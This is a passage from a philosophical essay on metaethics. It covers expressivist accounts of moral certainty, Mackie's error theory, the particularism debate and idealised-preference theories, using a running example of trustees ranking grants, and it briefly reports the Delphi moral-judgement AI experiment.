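Stability cannot serve as a measure of certainty either. In the chapter *Metaethical Implications* of their book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she has read, and is certain each time. They also imagine someone who at first thinks, on little evidence, that insects are very unlikely to have rights. As she learns more, her confidence may stay the same but become much more stable.

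If moral judgements are beliefs, the answer is easy. The trustee's certainty is how strongly she believes that caging hens is gravely wrong, and the seriousness of the wrong is part of what she believes. The problem looks even worse for an expressivist like Gibbard, who appeals to plans, than for one who appeals to desires, because it is not obvious that plans come in degrees.

One way to get more structure is to use two layers of desire. Importance could be the strength of a desire, such as the desire to keep one's promises, and certainty could be the strength of the desire to have that desire. Smith objects that the reverse assignment would be just as reasonable. MacAskill and colleagues add that the second desire can vary in strength for reasons unrelated to certainty. If a demon threatened to harm your family unless you wanted to keep all your promises, you'd very much want to want to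 keep them, however unsure you were that you ought to.

### Asking an improved self

Lenman suggests that when someone wonders whether an act is wrong, she is wondering what an improved version of herself would think of it. Her certainty that the act is wrong is her degree of belief that this improved self would disapprove, and the importance of the wrong is how strongly it would disapprove. For example, Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would like him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether it would like him to get married.

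This resembles the idealised-preference views, but Lenman does not claim that "wrong" *means* what an improved self would disapprove of. People describe the improved self in non-moral terms, such as "clever and fully informed", and call it *improved* because they want to follow its advice. Someone who admires other qualities can have a different adviser in mind and still make moral judgements. Ridge's *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* (2003) proposes much the same view and argues for this flexibility using the example of the Muggletonians, a sect that regarded reason and knowledge as pernicious. Its members understood moral words, but would have seen their fully informed selves as something like Satan.

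*Expressivism and moral certitude* (Bykvist and Olson, 2009) criticised both proposals, and MacAskill and colleagues restate the objections. Uncertainty about what a clever and fully informed person would want is uncertainty about psychology. A trustee could be certain that her improved self would fund C and still wonder whether C is best. Lenman's account cannot accommodate this doubt, which is the kind that makes the grant case difficult.

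Lenman partly anticipates this. He says that a person may have several advisers in mind and be unsure whether they would agree, and that an adviser might turn out not to recommend following its own advice. These doubts are real, but they are again about what possible people would want. Ridge first responded that ordinary people may not have degrees of certainty about their most basic conception of the good, as opposed to what follows from it. That seems wrong, since people do ask how confident they should be that only pleasure matters.

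By 2007 Ridge had changed his view. He now made certainty depend on the person's confidence about what her adviser would approve of, and on how strong her desire to follow the adviser is compared with her other desires. The second part was meant to capture the missing doubt, but it implies that a person can become less certain of all her moral views without reconsidering any of them. Suppose a trustee's desire to follow her adviser has a strength of 6, and her other desires average 3, for a ratio of 2. She then falls in love, and the average rises to 6. The ratio drops to 1, so she is less certain than before. Measuring the desire's strength on its own would avoid this, but depression would then wipe out moral certainty by weakening all desires together, yet depressed people can be quite sure of what is right. Ridge now calls the implication about falling in love "insane" and has given up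 the account.

### Degrees of being for blame

Andrew Sepielli's solution starts from a different problem about the word "not". There are three ways to negate "Jon thinks that murder is wrong". Jon might not think that murder is wrong, he might think that *not* murdering is wrong, or he might think that murder is *not wrong*. If thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it, the first two are easy to describe (Jon doesn't disapprove of murder, or he disapproves of not murdering), but there is no way to describe the third. Mark Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) makes the third describable by adding a further part to the attitude. To think that murder is wrong is to be *for blaming* for murder, and to think that it is not wrong is to be *for not blaming* for it.

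Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, points out that any expressivist theory with enough structure to handle sentences like these can also meet Smith's challenge. Certainty here is how strongly someone is for blaming, and importance is how severe the blame is. So the trustee is strongly for mildly blaming people who take stationery, and moderately for severely blaming people who cage hens.

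This does separate certainty from importance. But in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2012) think that many of their earlier objections still apply. Being for something is a motivating state, so a listless person would presumably be less strongly for blaming anyone, and would therefore count as less certain that cruelty is wrong. A utilitarian might be certain that murder is wrong but think that blame does more harm than good, and so not be for blaming murderers. People can also be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true, and it is unclear how a belief could be stronger than an attitude of a different kind.

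There is also the technical problem that certainty runs from 0 to 1, while desire has no maximum. Sepielli sets a maximum by analogy with probability. Someone who is fully certain that caging hens either is or isn't wrong is for (blaming or not blaming) to degree 1. If she is only 0.5 certain that it is wrong, she is more for (blaming or not blaming) than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, like preferring (being happy or not being happy) to being happy.

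In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor keeps the two layers but replaces "being for" with planning. On this view, to be 0.8 certain that eating meat is wrong is to plan, to degree 0.8, to blame people who eat it. Plans are more like beliefs than desires are, because they have to be consistent. Someone who plans to spend the afternoon in the library can't coherently also plan to stay at home, though she may well want to do both.

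Beddor offers two explanations of how plans can have degrees. On the first, a plan is a special sort of belief about what one will do, so its degree is a degree of belief. On the second, planning is a bundle of dispositions to do the thing, look for the means and avoid reopening the question. The degree of a plan is then the proportion of relevant situations in which the person shows these dispositions, much as a vase is more fragile if it would break in a higher proportion of falls. Simon Goldstein has argued that degrees of planning of this kind obey the probability axioms in rational people. Julia Staffel's 2019 paper on normative uncertainty discusses how expressivists could argue for those axioms.

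Beddor's proposal seems to handle maximal certainty. Everyone will either blame or not blame in every situation, so a maximal plan to do one or the other is trivial and needn't involve any preference. The proposal is less help with listlessness, because a depressed person might blame others in fewer situations, and on the dispositional version she would then count as less certain. It also implies that nobody could coherently be fully set on blaming people who eat meat while doubting that eating meat is wrong. Beddor grants that this combination may be coherent, but points out that every expressivist faces a similar difficulty, whatever attitude they use in place of a plan.

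Beddor's most useful contribution for the trustees may be the example of Ava, who knows all the facts about being a surgeon and being a philosopher but still can't decide which to become. No further information would help her, yet her indecision isn't mysterious. An expressivist can say that trustees who know everything about the grants are undecided in the same way.

Another proposal, in *Attitudinal ambivalence*, is that moral doubt is having conflicting attitudes to the same thing. But a person can be torn without thinking there is anything she doesn't know. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, raises this point against a different theory, which compares moral doubt to doubt about whether to call a man with thinning hair "bald". People agonise about whether they must give their money to charity, but not about who counts as bald.

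### Ridge's appeal to betting

Ridge now thinks that everyone who looked for more structure in moral judgements, including himself, was mistaken. Even in ordinary matters, credence is more like a pattern in what a person would risk, and is not part of the structure of a belief. Someone who crosses the road at a red light is betting that the drivers will stop, and how much she would stake on this shows how confident she is.

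People can bet on moral claims too, if they think something they care about depends on those claims. Ridge gives the example of a person who believes in karma. In a simplified version, suppose a trustee expects the same penalty for any wrong. If the most she would give up in order not to cage hens is half of what avoiding the penalty is worth to her, and she has no other stake in the matter, then she is about 50% certain that caging them is wrong. Most people don't believe in karma, so Ridge asks what they would choose in the nearest possible situation in which they did believe something like it.

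This seems to be the best solution. It measures moral and non-moral confidence on one scale, so comparisons with 2 + 2 = 4 make sense. Listlessness should also matter less, because it would reduce how much the trustee cares about both the penalty and what she gives up to avoid it.

But to make the bet she must be able to think "If caging hens is wrong, I'll be punished". Someone who says this isn't condemning anything, so expressivists must explain what "wrong" means inside an "if", a well-known difficulty called the Frege–Geach problem. Ridge accepts that the account depends on solving this problem. He claims only that if expressivists can solve their other problems, certainty is not an additional one. MacAskill and colleagues are more pessimistic about the earlier accounts, but they don't claim that no expressivist account could work.

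### Mackie's argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie agreed with expressivists that the world contains no moral facts, but he thought that ordinary moral judgements claim that it does. His argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who makes a moral judgement claims that there is an objective requirement, which applies to people whatever they happen to want.
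2. Such requirements would be unlike anything else in the universe. Mackie's model is Plato's Form of the Good, which tells anyone who knows it what to do and also moves her to do it.
3. People would need an equally unusual faculty to detect them, since neither the senses nor ordinary reasoning would do.
4. There is a simpler explanation of why people believe in objective requirements, which is that they project their own attitudes and their society's demands onto the world.
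5. So there are probably no such requirements, and judgements that claim there are, such as "We ought to fund C", are false.

Mackie also appealed to the depth of moral disagreement between societies, which he thought reflects different ways of life better than it reflects different degrees of insight into one set of facts. (Bart Streumer argues for error theory by another route, which starts from supervenience.)

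Naturalists reject the first premise. Railton, for example, thinks Hume's knave can know his conduct is unjust and have no reason to care. If moral judgements don't imply that the knave has reasons to act regardless of what he wants, facts about people's interests may be enough to make those judgements true. Many non-naturalists reject the second premise as Mackie states it, because they don't think moral facts motivate anyone by themselves.

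Jonas Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) answers the non-naturalists with an argument that does not depend on motivation. Olson thinks moral facts would be queer because they would have to count in favour of acts for everyone, regardless of their desires or the practices they had joined. The rules of chess, by contrast, give people reasons to move bishops diagonally only if they are playing chess.

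This version faces the "companions in guilt" objection, which Mackie took seriously. Evidence also seems to give people reasons to believe things regardless of what they want. If all such reasons are too queer to exist, then nobody has a reason of this kind to believe error theory. An error theorist can reply that the premises could still be true and the conclusion could follow from them. This reply is consistent, but anyone who finds it harder to give up reasons for belief than to accept a strange kind of fact has grounds for rejecting Olson's premise.

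### Standards without goodness

Error theory leaves much evaluation intact. Mackie points out that judges at sheepdog trials and people who grade apples apply agreed standards, so their verdicts can be true or false relative to those standards. A judge who gives the prize to the wrong dog makes a factual mistake. Likewise, if the trustees adopted the formula with *f* = 1 and *h* = 0.02, it would be true in the same sense that C beats B by 200 to 150.

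Error theorists deny that any standard is the correct one to adopt. On their view, a description can capture the trustees' standard in full, for every pair of outcomes, and still not be an account of the good. In practice, such a description may look much like the expressivist's complete plan. But expressivists think that "C is best" always expressed such a plan, while error theorists think it was a false claim about C.

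Error theorists must then decide what to do with moral talk. They can't answer on moral grounds, so they argue from what people want, or would want if they thought about it.

Abolitionists would give up morality. Ian Hinckfuss, in *The Moral Society* (1987), blamed it for supporting elites and making conflicts worse, and Richard Garner has argued similarly. Abolitionist trustees would say that they want the hens to stop suffering, and try to get the others to want it too. This might make compromise easier, since nobody would accuse anyone of injustice. But it would also deprive people of a way to press demands on those who don't share their wants.

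Fictionalists would keep using moral language but stop believing moral claims. Joyce compares this with a man who wants to exercise and tells himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups a day. Forty-nine would do nearly as well, but if he lets himself think so, he will soon be doing none. Moral thinking could protect people from temptation in a similar way, even if they would admit, when pressed, that it isn't true. The worry is that a strong temptation would lead them to remember that it isn't true. Olson recommends keeping the moral beliefs and setting them aside only when doing philosophy. This avoids the worry but asks people to keep beliefs they have concluded are false.

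Others would give moral words a new meaning. Sebastian Köhler and Ridge have suggested that if error theory is true, people could start using moral language as expressivists say they already do. The trustees could also redefine "best" as "scoring highest on our formula", and "C is best" would then be true. Of the three responses, only this one would give them true descriptive statements about which outcome is "better". But the first trustee could propose a definition with her own weights, under which A would be best, and neither definition would be more accurate. The trustees would have to argue about which one to adopt, and they could appeal only to what they already care about.

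## Whether the description could be stated

If the supervenience argument works, we can join complete descriptions of possible worlds with "or" to get a description that matches which outcomes are better. But that description could exist without anyone being able to state it. In *Willing Belief*, a reply to Bart Streumer's version of the argument, Schroeder (2018) points out that it could have uncountably many parts, so even an infinite list with a first item, a second item and so on would leave some out.

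Such a description would also have to mention things that have no name in any language. Streumer lets these things serve as their own names, so a pebble could be the word for itself. Schroeder objects that with this much freedom we could construct a "description" of any property, without assuming supervenience. We would list every possible thing that has the property, as in "is identical to this thing in this world, or to that thing in that world, or ...".

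Generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides agree that these enormous lists are not moral principles. The lists include much irrelevant information and don't explain why anything is right or good.

### Four things the description might be

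Imagine a record of the correct verdict on every pair of outcomes, with each outcome described in full. The record might be any of these:

1. A patternless list. Better outcomes have nothing descriptive in common, so the only way to give the verdicts is one at a time.
2. An unlearnable pattern. A rule generates all the verdicts, but it has, say, ten billion clauses, and nobody could memorise it or pick it up from examples.
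3. A tacit pattern. People can pick up the rule from examples and apply it to new cases, as children do with grammar, but they can't write it down.
4. A short set of principles. The rule fits on a page, as the trustees' formula does.

Supervenience is compatible with all four. If the truth is a patternless list, and there are infinitely many outcomes, nobody could state a complete account. If it is an unlearnable pattern, someone with a good enough memory could state one, but the trustees couldn't use it unaided. If it is a tacit pattern, they would do better to look for a person with good judgement than for a text. Only a short set of principles would give them something to read and apply.

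People can sometimes work out the principles behind a pattern they had followed only tacitly. Linguists, for example, have written down many rules that speakers had always followed without being able to state them. So the fact that nobody has yet written down the principles of ethics is only weak evidence that nobody could.

### McDowell on what a kind person knows

John McDowell doubts that there is a short set of principles. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge. On his account, a kind person reliably recognises what kindness requires of her in each situation, but nobody could turn what she knows into a code that someone without her sensitivity could apply. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, McDowell says that a person who knows what to do knows it by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way".

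Suppose a doctor has bad news for two patients. It would be kind to tell the first at once, because he has been lying awake wondering. The second wants to wait until her daughter arrives. We could write a rule about waiting for relatives, but a third patient may have asked for his son out of politeness and find it much harder to hear the news in front of him. The doctor deals with all three without consulting a rule. McDowell thinks that whatever rules we drew from her conduct, she would eventually meet a case where she could see that following them was unkind.

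Part of McDowell's argument concerns rules in general and comes from Wittgenstein. A pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and 12 understands "add 2". If she needed a further rule to interpret "add 2", that rule would need interpreting too, so at some point she just has to go on in the right way. If rules can't fully capture what she knows about adding, we shouldn't expect them to capture what the doctor knows about kindness.

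This may prove less than a particularist wants. If it is correct, it applies wherever people use concepts, so moral principles are no worse off than the rules of arithmetic or logic, and the trustees would gladly accept an account of the good as precise as "add 2". The doctor's way of judging also doesn't show that there are no rules behind it, since fluent speakers can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules.

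### Dancy on reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's case for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration may favour an act in one case but count for nothing, or against the act, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of breaking the law. That an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it. But if the law interferes in a part of private life where it has no business, the act's illegality can be a reason to do it, as a protest. Similarly, wiping the sweat from someone's brow is usually considerate, and that is a reason to do it, but it is no reason at all if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody.

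Reasons for belief also depend on context. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. Particularists don't see why moral reasons should be more regular.

The examples are about acts, but holism could also be true of outcomes. The pleasure of someone who enjoys watching hens suffer may not make an outcome better, and may make it worse. If the value of a year of healthy life could also depend on its context, the trustees' formula would be wrong whatever numbers they used, because it gives *f* and *h* fixed values.

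### Principles that name their own exceptions

A generalist can put the exceptions into the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Ridge and McKeever (2006) defend "generalism as a regulative ideal" in *Principled Ethics*, and they have argued that holism does not threaten principles of this sort. For example, under the principle that pleasure makes an outcome better unless it is malicious, pleasure counts in some cases and not in others, as holism allows, yet one sentence states the whole pattern.

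Dancy thinks that this strategy leads to ever longer principles. For example, a generalist might start with the principle that a promise is a reason to do what one promised. A promise to do something immoral may be no reason to do it, so she adds "unless the act is immoral". A promise extracted by threats may be no reason either, so she adds another clause, and there is no obvious point at which she can stop. Even if she does stop, Dancy says, the long principle only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in it. It does not describe a more complicated reason, because the fact that nobody threatened you is no reason to keep a promise and only allows your having promised to be one.

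This distinction matters more for explaining *why* an act is right than for the trustees' decision, since a guarantee would be enough for them to rank the grants. They need to know whether the exceptions ever end.

Ridge and McKeever's argument that they do begins with a person of practical wisdom, who can reliably tell what is right in all kinds of new situations. They argue that she could hardly do this if there were no end to the considerations that might matter, or to the conditions that might cancel or reverse them, so there must be a finite number of each, working in regular ways. Some critics deny that anyone is so reliable, and suggest that moral wisdom is a skill that can fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. That seems plausible, and it is a problem for the trustees, because few people have practised weighing hens against people not yet born.

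Selim Berker challenges particularists on how reasons combine. A *combinatorial function* takes all the reasons for and against an act and returns a verdict. The trustees' formula, which weights three quantities and adds them up, is a simple example for outcomes. Berker argues that particularists are committed to denying that any finite statement could give the correct function. But then it is hard to say what they mean by claiming that something "counts in favour" of an act. If the clinic's 100 healthy years count in favour of A, we expect to be able to say something about the difference they make when added to everything else. A particularist could accept that a finite statement of the function exists, but Berker thinks this would commit her to many exceptionless principles.

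### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have a more direct argument against a patternless list. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they start from the way descriptive information changes people's verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. We then learn that she did it to save a life, and decide that she was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we go back to our first view. Their argument is roughly this:

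1. People learn words such as "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply these words to new cases, in ways that other competent speakers can follow and often predict.
3. If the acts that count as right had no descriptive pattern, the examples would be no guide to the next case.
4. So there is a descriptive pattern, and people who have learned the word have picked it up.

A child who memorised the results of a thousand coin tosses would have only an even chance of predicting the next one. But children who have heard adults call a few hundred acts unkind can judge whether a new act is unkind much more accurately than chance.

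If the argument works, it rules out a patternless list and an unlearnable pattern, at least for the kinds of case that people judge competently. It doesn't show whether anyone could write the pattern down, or that the examples determine an answer about the grants. Lessons about sharing toys and visiting sick relatives fit a formula with *h* = 0.001 as well as one with *h* = 0.02, so two people could learn from the same examples and still reach different answers about the hens.

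### A pattern visible only from the inside

In a 1981 paper, McDowell had already suggested how a particularist might resist step 3. The acts we call cruel may have something in common that lets us recognise new ones, namely that they are cruel. But someone who didn't share our evaluative outlook and had only descriptive words might see no similarity among them. Philosophers call such concepts *shapeless* with respect to the descriptive.

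*Naturalism and Normativity* compares this with trying to classify tin openers using only physics. Some are levers, some have wheels and some have motors, and physics has no concept of purpose to explain why they belong together. A person who understands wanting to open a tin can learn the word "tin opener" from three or four examples.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also object to shapelessness on the basis of what they consider a platitude. A word applies to a thing because of how the thing is, so the things it applies to ought to have something in common in how they are. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), Tsu argues that this gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness, and that particularists can still accept it.

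However, the comparison with tin openers may help the generalist. Descriptive language includes the notion of purpose, even though physics does not. "A tool for opening tins" covers all tin openers without using an evaluative word. We can also use descriptive language to say what people and animals feel, want and intend, and much of what makes an act cruel seems to be of that kind. To show that cruelty is shapeless, McDowell would need to show that no pattern appears even when we use all of this descriptive language.

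The strength of the claim also matters. On a weak version of shapelessness, no descriptive pattern is part of the *meaning* of "cruel". Someone could accept this and still hope to study cruel acts and discover what they share. On the strong version, they share no descriptive pattern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, we probably can't settle whether the strong version is true just by thinking about moral concepts, so we would have to look at the cases.

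Even if the strong version is true of the acts, a descriptive account might instead describe the people who judge them. If we could specify a kind person's outlook in psychological terms, we could say that cruel acts are the ones people with this outlook would recoil from in a certain way. This is an idealised-preference view limited to cruelty, and like the others it is easy to state but hard to apply.

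### An experiment on learnability

There is some direct evidence that people's moral judgements follow a pattern that can be learned from examples. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained an AI system called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. Its answers matched the human ones on 92.8% of the examples kept back for testing, and on 86.9% when it was trained on only a thousandth of the training examples. Delphi also handled some of the changes of context that particularists emphasise. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, that doing so to save a child is okay, and that doing so to please a child is wrong. But the test examples came from the same sources as the training ones, and Delphi was less dependable outside them. It called eating with the left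 hand in India normal, though people there consider it offensive, and it failed to affirm basic human rights for various groups in 1.3% of test statements. It could also go wrong on strange questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises an earlier version for mixing moral judgements with medical advice and religious rules. The pattern Delphi learned is stored in a network built on a model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, which nobody can read as a set of principles.

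Predicting people's judgements doesn't show that the judgements are correct, and Jiang and colleagues say they were not trying to prescribe a "moral truth". If nearly everyone in the sample gave hens no weight, a perfect predictor would give them no weight either, and it would be just as accurate even if hens mattered a great deal. The argument from learning has the same limitation. It may show a pattern in what people call right, but showing that what is right follows the same pattern takes a further argument.

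### Streumer's argument

Streumer has used the difficulty of stating a description as an argument against naturalism itself. In outline:

1. If moral properties are descriptive properties, it is possible to say which descriptive properties they are.
2. To say which, we would have to find the properties that fit people's moral beliefs after as much debate and reflection as possible.
3. Some people's moral beliefs might still conflict at that point.
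4. In that case, either no properties would fit, or different properties would fit different people's beliefs.
5. So it is not possible to say which descriptive properties moral properties are, and they are not descriptive.

"Possible" is meant broadly here. It is enough if somebody in some possible world could say which properties they are, so the description's length alone is not the problem.

Suppose the first trustee would still favour *f* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.001 after unlimited reflection, and the third would still favour *f* = 1 and *h* = 0.02. If we combine their beliefs into one theory of what is best, the theory is inconsistent and nothing satisfies it. If we keep their beliefs apart, "best" refers to one property when the first trustee uses it and another when the third does. "A is best" and "C is best" would then both be true, although the trustees think at least one of them is mistaken.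 Streumer combines this argument with his supervenience argument, which concludes that there are no moral properties except descriptive ones. Together, the two arguments imply that there are no moral properties at all, which is how he arrives at error theory.

Jackson relies on moral functionalism to find the right properties, so step 3 matters to him. He says he hopes and believes everyone would end up with the same moral beliefs. He also thinks the properties need to fit those beliefs only roughly, just as physicists identified what "atom" refers to by finding something that roughly satisfied atomic theory, without expecting all of the theory to be true. Requiring only a rough fit would allow for small remaining disagreements. It seems less helpful with the trustees, since the third trustee gives a hen twenty times as much weight as the first does.

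He can also question step 1 if it is meant to require a statement that people could use. *Naturalism and Normativity* reports that he accepts that ethics might be infinitely long and patternless from a descriptive point of view, and that people might therefore need ethical language in practice. Moral properties would still be descriptive, but this would not give the trustees a description.

Railton can answer that his definition is a revision, so it does not have to fit everything people now believe about morality. Streumer replies that people are deeply attached to the belief that conflicting moral judgements can't both be true, and that a definition which contradicts this belief changes too much to count as a revision. But a revised definition could set one standard for everyone, as Railton's account of moral rightness does, rather than make both trustees right, and nobody could object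 that such a definition was impossible to state.

The weakest step is probably the second, because reflective agreement is only one way to determine what a moral word refers to. In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), Streumer tries to cover the others by asking what makes a moral word pick out a certain descriptive property. He argues that if the answer is a descriptive condition on how people use the word, some appalling judgements are guaranteed to be true. He imagines Fred, whose depraved community's use of "right" is causally regulated by whether an act maximises suffering. On a theory like Boyd's, Fred would speak truly when he called recreational torture right.

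Laskowski (2018), in *Reductivism, Nonreductivism and Incredulity About Streumer's Error Theory*, suggests that a naturalist could add a condition, perhaps that nobody has the concept of rightness unless she wants to avoid maximising suffering. Fred's word would then sound like "right" but mean something else, so the theory would not make torture right. Schroeder objects more generally that Streumer considers only a few of the possible theories of how words get their meanings. Two of Streumer's three options concern what people *would* say under certain conditions, and Schroeder thinks a reasonable theory is unlikely to take that form. If reference magnetism is correct, for example, "best" could refer to one property even if the trustees never agreed about it. The sentence "*f* = 1 and *h* = 0.02" might then state exactly which property it was, whether or not anyone could know this.

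Streumer himself has since offered naturalists a reply to the charge that their view makes conflicting judgements both true. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, takes a very simple theory, on which "wrong" picks out whatever the user of the word disapproves of. If Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't, his judgement that lying is wrong and her judgement that it isn't both seem to be true. Streumer proposes that the relevant user is the person assessing the judgement. Susan assesses Fred's judgement by her own attitudes, so she counts it as false. If she says that one of them must be mistaken, that claim is also about her attitudes, in particular her disapproval of people responding to the same facts in opposite ways. Streumer borrows these moves from expressivists and suggests that the remaining difference between this view and expressivism is unimportant.

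If this works, a naturalist can say that the trustees really disagree and that at least one of them is wrong. But, as with the expressivist's complete plans, each trustee can call the others wrong by her own standards, and a fourth trustee who hasn't made up her mind can't use the theory to decide whose description to accept.

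## Whether idealised preferences would give one answer

Streumer's argument relies on the possibility that people's moral beliefs would still conflict after unlimited reflection. Defenders of idealised preferences have more reason than most to worry about this, because on their view the correct *f* and *h* are whatever *S* would settle on under conditions *C*. Two trustees who met those conditions might settle on different weights. Even a single trustee might get several answers, if there is more than one way to idealise her preferences.

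### Comparing lives from the inside

Suppose a young woman has to choose between joining a silent religious order and touring as a musician, and wants to know which life would be better for her. On Railton's view, the answer depends on what her fully informed self, or adviser, would want her to want. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. Part of what matters about a life is what it is like to live it, and the adviser may not be able to learn that from a description. So she has to live both lives, and she might do this in two ways.

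If she lived the two lives one after the other and remembered everything, the first would change her experience of the second. A nun who remembered forty years of applause would presumably experience silence differently from one who didn't. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of an adviser who goes through many lives that all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would fully shock her only once, although in every one of those lives it would shock the person whose life it was.

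Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience each one as its owner does, but she would still have to compare them at some point, and she might prefer whichever life she had just lived, the convent or touring. If she got all her memories back, she would know both lives, but she must also have some temperament and priorities of her own, and her verdict may depend on them. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. It also arises between different ages of the same person, because the adviser could be an improved version of the woman at twenty or at fifty.

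Sobel suspects that removing a person's limitations may also remove her capacity to value things. In a passage that Murphy quotes, he says that these limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone who expects about forty working years has to care about which projects she finishes. An adviser who has lived through every possible career might not care about this in the same way, or at all.

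Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar objection about choices that change a person's character. Norlin (1995) explains it with ice cream. Someone who picks licorice over peach keeps the tastes she had before, so one person can try both and report back. But someone deciding whether to spend her life attending to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is choosing which sensibilities to have. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she might have no personality left with which to prefer one.

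Rosati's other objection is that even a coherent adviser might have no authority. To understand how much a blunt woman hurts her friends, the adviser needs empathy, which the woman may not have. The adviser's wishes may then move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals also help motivate her. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen. This reply seems right for her, but it doesn't cover a woman who is content to be blunt.

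Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds the link between a person's good and her motives attractive, but doubts that full information would preserve it. For example, going through a life repeatedly might leave a fully informed adviser bored, bitter or indifferent, so her verdict could depend on how many times she had gone through it. J. David Velleman had raised a more general difficulty in 1988. No actual person can know everything, so imagining that a person does means altering her mind considerably, and this could be done in many ways. If they lead to different preferences, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

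Defenders can remove some of these problems by stipulating that the adviser never gets bored and remembers every life perfectly. But they must still give her some character while she compares the lives, and a perfect memory doesn't determine which one. As Norlin points out, Rosati doesn't prove that an ideal adviser is impossible. The more serious possibility is that there are many such advisers and they disagree.

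### Less information, or a rougher ranking

One reply is to require less than full information. Murphy observes that Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms would defeat desire-based theories only if those theories required full information. Norlin similarly suggests that an adviser might know everything the person herself is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such a view. Shemmer reaches a related conclusion by arguing that an informed self can't reasonably want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so what it can want for her depends on what information it could reliably convey to her.

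If the adviser's information is limited, the woman choosing between the convent and the stage would consult someone recognisably like herself, who has perhaps spent a year in each. This makes the adviser easier to imagine but brings back some of the errors that full information was meant to remove. Loeb objects that limiting the information to the science of a person's own day would make what is good for her depend implausibly on when she lived. A heavy smoker in 1900, for instance, would have had no informed reason to stop if nobody then knew what smoking did to the lungs. Someone must also choose which experiences the adviser has, because a year is only a sample of either life, and different samples could lead to different preferences.

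Campbell keeps the very well-informed adviser but requires less of her ranking. His adviser can enter any of a person's possible lives, forget herself while she is there, and recall everything afterwards. She compares the lives two at a time. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, none for each it loses, and one when she can't tell which is better. Suppose she can't tell whether life X is better than Y, or Y better than Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, which is a usable order even though two of her three comparisons were ties.

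Campbell expects, with good reason, that different advisers will agree on the scores, because he asks them to judge how satisfying each life *feels* rather than which life they would want. If someone enjoyed strawberry ice cream intensely and chocolate only moderately, anyone who could have exactly those two experiences should be able to tell which was better. The adviser's own priorities don't matter, so she might find that the most satisfying life open to a person was a serial killer's and rank it first without wanting anyone to live it.

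This is a sensible answer to the problem of too many voices, but it works because the amount of satisfaction in a life is a fact independent of the advisers, so those who detect it accurately will agree. An adviser whose *wants* are supposed to determine what is good has no such independent fact to detect. Campbell does not claim to have solved the problem for Railton, and a defender of idealised preferences who adopted his solution would be accepting hedonism.

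The remaining reply is to accept some of the disagreement. If some equally good advisers would recommend the convent and others the stage, the two lives may be incomparable. A complete account of the good can allow for this, as long as it specifies which pairs of outcomes are incomparable. People also use vague words without trouble, and they don't conclude that there are no bald men just because some men are borderline cases.

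Accepting some incomparability is a fair reply if the disagreement is limited. If most important choices between lives were borderline, the view would rarely determine what was good for a person.

### Choosing the ideal conditions

Whether the disagreement is limited depends on which ways of improving a person count. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been sympathetic to idealised-preference views, argued that their defenders have no satisfactory way to decide which improvements count.

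He starts from the view that people's values are a mix of desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict. Idealising is supposed to make them coherent, but many processes could do that, including brainwashing and a blow to the head. A defender of idealising therefore has to separate the processes that improve someone's values from those that merely replace them. She can't say that the good processes are the ones that lead to the right values, because on her view the right values are whatever the good processes produce.

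Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and wonders whether her ideal self has read it. She now thinks of the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it was enlightening. She can predict this reaction correctly and still not know which of the two opinions to trust.

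A defender might try to choose the conditions in any of these ways:

1. She could appeal to something that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, such as full information.
2. She could appeal to the person's actual attitudes about how to reflect.
3. She could appeal to the attitudes that the person would have about this if she were improved.

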